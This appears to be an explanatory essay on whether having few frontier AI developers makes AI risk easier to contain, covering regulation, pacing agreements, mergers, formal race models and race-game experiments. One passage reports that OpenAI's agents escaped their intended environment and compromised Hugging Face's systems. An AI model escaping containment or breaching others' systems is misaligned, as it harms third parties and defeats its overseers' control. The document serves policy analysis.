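# Can AI risk be contained while only a few companies build frontier models? The case for and against relying on concentration

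## The dispute and the strategies that depend on few developers

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. A company sets the weights by training the model, which means running vast amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialized chips. Training the most capable models costs so much that only a handful of companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far are called frontier developers.

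Some people who worry about what these models could do see the small number of developers as an opportunity. A government can watch five companies more closely than five hundred, and a group of five chief executives might agree to slow down when a much larger group could not. Such plans are concentration-based strategies, meaning they work only while few actors can build the most capable models. Critics doubt them for different reasons. Some think dangerous capabilities spread too fast for any such plan to work. Others think the danger starts inside the few companies, or that these companies' control of the technology is itself the danger.

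### Who counts, and what concentration means

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A "large frontier developer" also has gross revenue above $500 million a year, according to Mondaq. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models, instead defines them as any generally capable models that perform near the state of the art. The two definitions will probably diverge, because more companies will cross the fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, while the group at the actual frontier may stay small or even shrink.

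Concentration is the degree to which frontier development is limited to a few firms. It is low when many firms compete, higher in an oligopoly of a few, and highest in a monopoly. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could. Training is a huge fixed cost and answering one more query costs little, so a firm's average cost falls as it serves more customers. The scarcity of data, chips and skilled staff also keeps newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

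A market with few firms can still be competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other in capability. Developers that close together can still end up in a race, where the reward for finishing first is large enough to tempt them to trade safety for speed.

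### Three risks that respond differently to the number of developers

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "AI risk" as one thing. At least three kinds matter here:

- Misuse by outsiders: someone uses a model to break into computer systems, say, or to help build a biological weapon.
- Loss of control by the developer: the company's own system does things that nobody running it intended, and they cannot reliably stop it.
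- Abuse of power: the people who control the models, whether executives or officials, use them to dominate everyone else.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as labor market disruption. Abuse of power by a developer has no separate heading in the report, but it is a separate problem because it can arise even if the technology works perfectly. The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This guess assumes that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want.

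Having few developers seems to reduce the risk of misuse, since an outsider has fewer places to get a dangerous model. The effect on loss of control is unclear because it depends on whether rivalry makes developers careless, and one careless developer may be enough to lose control. The risk of abuse of power is almost by definition greater with fewer developers. A person can therefore consistently favor concentration when thinking about bioweapons and fear it when thinking about coups.

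### Four strategies

One strategy is to regulate the few frontier developers. The California law requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of its models, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. *Certified Safe* goes much further and proposes approval regulation, modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need a Training Authorization. The regulator would monitor training and work with the developer to draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could deploy the model only after it had passed. The proposal relies on the pool of models being small because dangerous capabilities require so much investment. A regulator could perhaps put a dozen models a year through this process,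 but not thousands.

A developer can restrict a model's release by giving it to selected users before the public, or only to them. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the US government was already restricting the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models by June 2026, when new models had become markedly better at finding weaknesses in software. Restricting release gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, but only until a competitor offers an equally capable model to everyone.

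*Coordinate among rivals.* In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, if that ever becomes necessary, and that the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for it that September. The obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that a company may expect its competitors to keep going even if it holds back. Developers also worry that talking to each other will bring antitrust trouble, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A small group can more easily reach a deal and notice when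 a member breaks it.

*Merging the work into one project.* This would be the most complete form of coordination, and versions of the idea have been around for years. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind, now part of Google, once hoped to gather the field's talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then "double-check things at their leisure".

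The fullest analysis of a merger is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought. It considers what would change if Western countries put all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can) into a single project. Racing between Western companies would fall, though maybe not by much, because teams inside the project could still race each other, regulation might have calmed the rivalry anyway, and companies would no longer compete to look safer than their rivals. Pooling chips might widen the American lead over China and leave room to pause later, but the merger might instead prompt China to centralize too. The effect on security is just as uncertain, because a single project has fewer systems to defend but is a much more tempting target. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is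 that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

### The case for acting while developers are few

Antitrust regulators are suspicious of mergers between direct competitors because competition speeds up progress and lowers prices. AI Impacts points out that this reasoning depends on faster progress being good. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, faster progress may be harmful and mergers between rivals may help.

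Vipra and Korinek apply a similar idea to AI in a paper mostly about competition policy. They write that competition might speed up development so much that society has no time to install guardrails, and might lead developers to do too little safety research. In that scenario, they consider monopoly by a responsible developer preferable to "breakneck competition". They also report AI safety researchers' argument that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. By early 2023, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published statements that gave priority to safety. Someone who believes those statements has a reason to let the current leaders stay ahead, so that companies with other goals don't take their place.

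Strategies that depend on few developers work best early, if they work at all. A rule adopted while only four companies hold a dangerous capability can cover nearly every copy of it. Once a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, nobody can recall it. Asawa and Gonzalez note that there is currently no way to enforce safeguards on such a model after a broad release. A year after an open release, the same rule would therefore bind mainly people who would have acted responsibly without it.

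Vipra and Korinek do not advocate monopoly, though. Their argument requires a *responsible* developer, and they doubt that developers will keep to their stated intentions, because the profit motive persists and large technology companies have invested in the developers that profess the most concern for safety. They also argue that concentration could increase the danger. A few large firms earning monopoly profits can afford bigger training runs sooner and can corner the supply of chips and talent, so dangerous capabilities might arrive faster than in a market with many firms and thin margins. Either competition or concentration may therefore speed up development, and the paper does not estimate which effect is larger.

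A concentrated industry with enormous sums at stake also has a strong incentive to lobby. This raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Capture would undermine the monitoring that having few firms is supposed to make easy. Vipra and Korinek recommend both keeping the market open to new entrants and holding existing firms to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

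### Obsolete, leaky or harmful

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is a forceful early argument that the strategy is obsolete. In it, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license model development. He wrote that a model is a file of numbers, which people can steal through bribery or blackmail and then copy for free. He added that others could train their own for about $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford, and that volunteers could even pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers to do so.

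Part of this argument is weaker now because it has become harder for others to train their own frontier models. By 2026 the full cost of training a new one had reached into the billions, according to Konwinski (2026) in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The argument about copying does not depend on training costs, however, because models can still be stolen, openly released or distilled. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. Even the head of a frontier developer does not seem to plan around the number of developers staying small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reasons about a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

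Another objection is that the strategy fails because keeping a model away from outsiders does not prevent accidents at the frontier developers themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects the episode with a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no developer has solved alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

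Pachocki and Amodei both signed the pacing statement, so for them the incidents are a reason for the few frontier developers to coordinate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks a handful of unchecked companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. The leak objection is strongest against restricted release, which limits outsiders' access. It is weaker against outside regulation, which could also cover training.

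A final group holds that the strategy is harmful because it concentrates power. Howard belongs to this group too, though he also says that rules cannot stop models from spreading. These positions seem to conflict, but he argues that the rules would fail against the rich and criminals while limiting everyone else to a narrow, supervised service. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that cyberattacks and biological weapons are real dangers, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe because it keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues on more economic grounds that competition among developers would keep the US industry from becoming a monoculture and make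 the country more resilient.

Many in this camp distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Critics cited in Allyn's (2026) *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were trying to catch up. Amodei, who himself heads an AI company, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

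### Is the choice a false one?

Asawa and Gonzalez think the debate has become a choice between two bad outcomes: powerful open models without adequate safety oversight, or power consolidated in a few companies. They take both fears seriously, but they are most concerned that expertise is concentrated in the same companies as the models. Policymakers have to rely largely on frontier developers for advice on how to regulate them, and outside evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions with the staff and computing power to work at the frontier, secure access to models for trusted researchers, and norms of disclosure somewhere between secrecy and unrestricted release. They draw an imperfect analogy to medicine, where private companies develop drugs but don't alone decide whether those drugs are approved.

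This criticism is fair, though fewer people hold extreme positions than the two-camp picture suggests. Konwinski also rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons, and Vipra and Korinek combine open entry with strict standards. The proposal is also, by its own account, a sketch. Frontier developers would still have to grant outsiders access, voluntarily or under compulsion, and someone would have to provide billions of dollars. If anything, the proposal would be easier to carry out with few developers to inspect than with many, so the question of market structure remains.

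### What evidence would decide between them

The positions above sound like differences of temperament, but each rests on claims about the world that evidence could bear out or undermine.

Obsolescence depends on lead time, the months between a capability first appearing at a frontier developer and its becoming available outside that small group. Researchers could measure it by comparing the dates at which frontier and open-weight models reach the same level, preferably on dangerous skills as well as general benchmarks. The lead then has to be compared with the time defenders need, which varies by task. Six months may be ample for patching a web browser but far too short for building up vaccine production.

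The claim that fewer developers would be more careful needs evidence about behavior. Formal models can show under what assumptions it holds, and experiments or the history of other industries can show whether people act that way. The answer can determine whether having fewer developers reduces risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers independently has a 4% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. Merging the five into one cuts that to 4% if the merged project is as careful as each of the five was. If monopoly profits or a race with China raised the merged project's risk to 20%, the merger would make an accident slightly more likely. Reducing the number of developers also can't bring the total risk below that of the last one remaining.

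A record of incidents would help test the objection that risk escapes from developers, if it showed where each incident began, whether rivalry contributed, who found out and how quickly. Companies' records of keeping their safety commitments matter too. The case for trusting a small group is stronger if developers kept those commitments even when doing so hurt their business. Evidence that they dropped them under pressure from competitors supports the theory that racing is the problem, but weakens the hope that the companies in the race will fix it.

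Showing that concentration causes harm requires cases in which developers used their position to shape rules, shut out competitors or cut off customers. It also requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Forethought explains why this comparison matters. If power would become highly concentrated even with several projects, merging them would add less concentration than it seems to.

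No amount of data will settle the parts of the disagreement about how much risk of dictatorship a society should accept in exchange for a lower risk of engineered pandemics, and about who has the right to decide.

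## Formal models: do fewer developers mean a safer race?

How careful a developer chooses to be depends partly on its rivals. Economists and political scientists study such choices with formal models. They write down what each developer wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change on its own. They can use such a model to work out what would have to be true for a race among fewer developers to be safer, but not to find out how dangerous AI is, because the danger is one of the inputs.

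### Why an extra rival makes caution less worthwhile

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote a simple model that several later papers build on. Some number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between zero and some maximum.
- The safety level is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
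- Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who builds the AI) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 minus the enmity if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

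Suppose the maximum capability is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions and all choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s, so the expected gain is sε/2. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/n.

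With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, s is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. A team gains the same amount by cutting a corner however many teams there are, but with more teams, each is less likely to win without cutting one and so has less to lose by doing it.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the same example, the probability of disaster works out as follows:

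| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk in this model, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, while a strong team expects to win without doing so. The strongest team always wins, so the winner is risky only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its gap over the runner-up divided by the enmity, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by choosing a lower level. Two strong teams that learn they are nearly equal will therefore both skimp on safety. In the example, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and only 0.33 with five.

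Neither result holds in every case. If maximum capability and enmity are both halved, the risk with two teams is 56% when they know only their own capabilities and 42% when they also know each other's. Adding teams can also make the race safer. With a maximum capability of 10 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when teams know only their own capabilities, because a large field is unlikely to consist entirely of weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge, since splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

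### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

A team with the tiniest advantage in that model wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption in a model of two competing states. The probability that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. At m = 60 the same lead wins almost every time, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the older one.

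Decisiveness (m) determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below it. Two rivals who know they are close will cut safety drastically if a small advantage decides everything. If luck matters more, cutting safety gains them little and they quickly become more careful, while a weak competitor that can't see its rival's capabilities is slower to adjust.

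Their historical example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

It's hard to say how decisive the race for frontier AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on an existing one, which describes new AI models fairly well. But the leading companies have stayed within months of one another, and none has won outright.

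The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous once the loser's precautions matter as well. A side that takes precautions bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while its rival gets some of the added safety. This version seems closer to AI, where the company that finishes second still has a powerful system.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

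*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that its arrival is catastrophic. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

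There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). UChicago Harris is the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

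*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the mathematics of investment timing to reach a similar conclusion, and calls these conditions the "suicide region". A firm bears the loss from a shared catastrophe whether it races or holds back, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares the two options. The paper proposes private liability, which falls only on the firm responsible. No court will collect damages after human extinction, but the paper argues that liability could still help because a firm can't tell beforehand whether an alignment failure would be survivable. Fear of being sued over a survivable disaster could therefore also deter deployments that risk a much worse one.

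In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting each firm's resources, for example by restricting its access to chips, always delays AGI, but it makes catastrophe less likely only when there are many firms. When there are few, extra resources reduce the risk, because a firm can use them for safety as well as for speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market, where regulation would be easiest. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

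A government could also enter the race with its own project and put safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. A private firm could have a similar effect if it convincingly committed to going slowly, since its rivals would have less reason to hurry. The benefit depends on rivals believing that the project or firm will stay cautious even when it is losing.

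### How much faster do rivals go?

Gan (2026) models the race quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research.

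The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Having an AI system of a given capability adds some hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds more with each step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both hazards. Going slower means developers reach each level of capability with more of this knowledge but also spend longer at each level. The "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

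A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the future profits of all of them. Suppose there are three developers, each responsible for a third of the industry's hazard, and one is considering whether to finish a month later:

1. By slowing down alone, it avoids only a third of the hazard that all three would avoid by slowing down together. This is the hazard externality.
2. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it 0.25%.
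3. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and being a month later costs about 2.5% of its expected profits.

The developer waits only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, so the value of a month must be at least about 8.3%. A common rule that delays all three developers lowers this threshold, because nobody falls behind, someone still wins the prize, and the industry as a whole avoids the full hazard. Delay is then worthwhile for the industry whenever the value of a month is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

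For any number of developers N, the racing hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each developer accounts for a smaller part of the hazard. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though the prize's share shrinks somewhat.

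In the calibration, three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The racing figures are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% research share, then chose the value of κ that makes it an equilibrium. The model's results are the figures under the common rule, which show how far the same developers would slow down if a rule bound all of them.

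The race for the prize seems to matter most, but its share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which force is removed first. If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the developers would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the prize accounts for only 39%, because each force makes the other stronger. With an assumed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap when it is calculated first and 20% when it is calculated second, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

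### Adding and removing developers

The number of developers has a large effect in the calibration:

| Racing developers | Required value of a month | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth developer changes nothing, because four developers already put everything except the 5% for safety into capability research. With a single developer, the formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, because that developer has no rival to beat and no other developer's hazard to ignore.

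Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by only 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. If the rule is achievable, there is much less reason to want fewer companies. The rows also don't represent mergers. Each developer has its own computing power, so the two-developer case leaves out the third company's chips. A merged company would keep those chips and could use them to go faster.

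The table also assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Adding developers can then lead each one to do less capability research, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what it stands to gain. In the calibrated cases, total risk still rises with each added developer from one to five, but this is not a general theorem.

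### Could openness slow the race?

Gan shows that openness could slow AI down, although people usually expect it to speed AI up by letting everyone build on everyone else's work. Suppose every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, and so works from the same frontier. No one can get ahead, which ends the contest for the prize. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward, so it affects the whole industry's hazard and arrival date in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs speed against danger just as a common rule would, and research falls to the same 0.06% of computing power.

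The result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that research. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too.

Releasing a model's weights also differs from publishing every research finding as it appears. A company can release the weights of last year's model while keeping its newest methods secret, in which case the race for the prize continues. The formal model also doesn't include outsiders who misuse what developers publish. It gives a reason to think that sharing research among developers could calm a race, which is a weaker claim than that open-weight models make the world safer.

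### Restraint, audits and the need for a common rule

One developer's restraint achieves fairly little. If one of the three drops to the 0.06% research share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. When one of three developers slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. These results are less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of a firm that commits to caution and leads its rivals to do the same.

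Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk by making developers put more effort into safety. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%. The risk stays that high partly because developers respond to the greater safety by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits and oversight work in practice.

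A common rule would raise the same antitrust worries as other deals between developers, but Gan argues for treating standards on the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. The rule would move computing power from research to customers, who would get more use of current models but wait longer for better ones. The model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers gain overall, and Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Developers would still be tempted to break the rule, because one that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning the prize.

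The paper lists several other limits. Developers choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't react as the race unfolds. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do, safety research doesn't benefit from that growth, and revenue from customers doesn't affect their choices. The common rule also maximizes only the developers' own expected profits. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which might justify going slower still, and the public's gain from getting better AI sooner.

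The calibration fails in some plausible cases. No value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium if the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Developers would still race in such a world, but the prize would no longer explain why.

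### When two developers hold each other back

In most of these models, developers choose only once. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. In the model, the capability level the world can safely handle rises at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

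To race is to go at full speed, and to pace is to keep to the safe level. Which of them the firms choose depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarizes how dangerous racing is:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they can't sustain lasting restraint from an even start at the safe level.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.
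- In between, either can happen.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The lower one is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard exceeds it, both would be better off pacing together. But a firm that slows down while its rival races also loses its lead, so racing can persist until the hazard passes the higher threshold. In one example with the hazard between the two thresholds, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

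Even two firms that could easily watch each other will race if both think the danger is small. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms each make pacing more likely. If capabilities are already far above the safe level, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. This supports the view that restraint is easier to agree on before capabilities get that far ahead of safety.

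Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a rival learns of a company's new model only when the company deploys it, six months after building it. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a company that breaks the agreement gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. The rival can then race in response but can't erase that lead. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough, though when the danger is high enough it can survive any delay. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models would help by shortening the delay.

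This does not contradict the result that information makes a race more dangerous, because companies in the two models can respond to information in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so teams that learn they are close can only cut them. Here, a firm can keep its promise for as long as it sees the other firm keeping its own. Transparency about capabilities is therefore more useful as part of an agreement to slow down than without one.

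### Where competition makes firms more careful

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closer to the usual view that competition is good for customers. In its setup, one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such mistakes lose an agency money and damage its reputation, and it can reduce them by collecting more data and training the model further.

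In this model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore its rivals' loss, so a cartel would spend less on safety.

Competition for customers thus encourages safety in this model, while competition for the prize encourages haste in Gan's, because the models differ in who bears the harm from an accident. The travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, while a developer that causes a catastrophe harms everyone else as well as itself. Tsoy says the model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It applies to harms such as toxic output and bad advice, and only to the extent that the firm itself loses from them.

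Even for those harms, more firms don't necessarily mean more safety. The comparison is between competing firms and coordinating firms. As the number of competing firms grows, each invests less in safety because its profits are smaller. The provider of the underlying model has more reason to invest when more firms use it, since its work benefits all of them, but it may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Adding a firm lowers total investment in safety when there are few firms, but can raise it when there are many.

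Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experience for free, in which case too few firms enter the market.

### The assumptions that drive the results

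The case for fewer developers is strongest when the reward for being first is large and the damage from an accident falls on everyone. Both conditions can be changed without changing the number of companies. In Gan's calibration, making the contest for the prize half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three developers produces. Making it easy for customers to switch to a later, better model might have that effect.

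All the arguments for slowing down also depend on the extra time being useful. In Gan's model, if safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add months of danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safe level rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Neither model explains where progress on safety comes from, and a slowdown in which companies did no better safety work would achieve much less than the calculations suggest.

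Developers in these models are also mostly alike. They may differ in skill, but usually none is more reckless than the others. In reality, it would matter a great deal which company disappeared, but a merger led by the most careful developer would look the same as one led by the least careful in a model that only counts firms.

The models also leave out misuse by outsiders and abuse of power by developers. A single developer does well in Gan's formula because it has no rivals to race against, but the formula omits the risk of having no one to restrain it.

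## Experiments: race games and changes in competition elsewhere

Formal models assume that developers work out which option benefits them most and then choose it. Researchers can check this by having people play a small artificial race and recording their choices. They can also study whether safety changed in industries where competition changed. The artificial races resemble AI development more closely, but the players have only a few pounds at stake. Firms in real industries have far more at stake, but they aren't racing to invent anything.

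### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and told each of them to act for a company racing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

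At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Races last nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, they can expect only 27 each. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets 5.4. That player would therefore do better by also choosing Unsafe, although both would do better if they both chose Safe.

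| Maximum risk | People who finished | Expected units if both always choose Safe | Expected units if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted by theory | Unsafe choices people made after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 104 | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 139 | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

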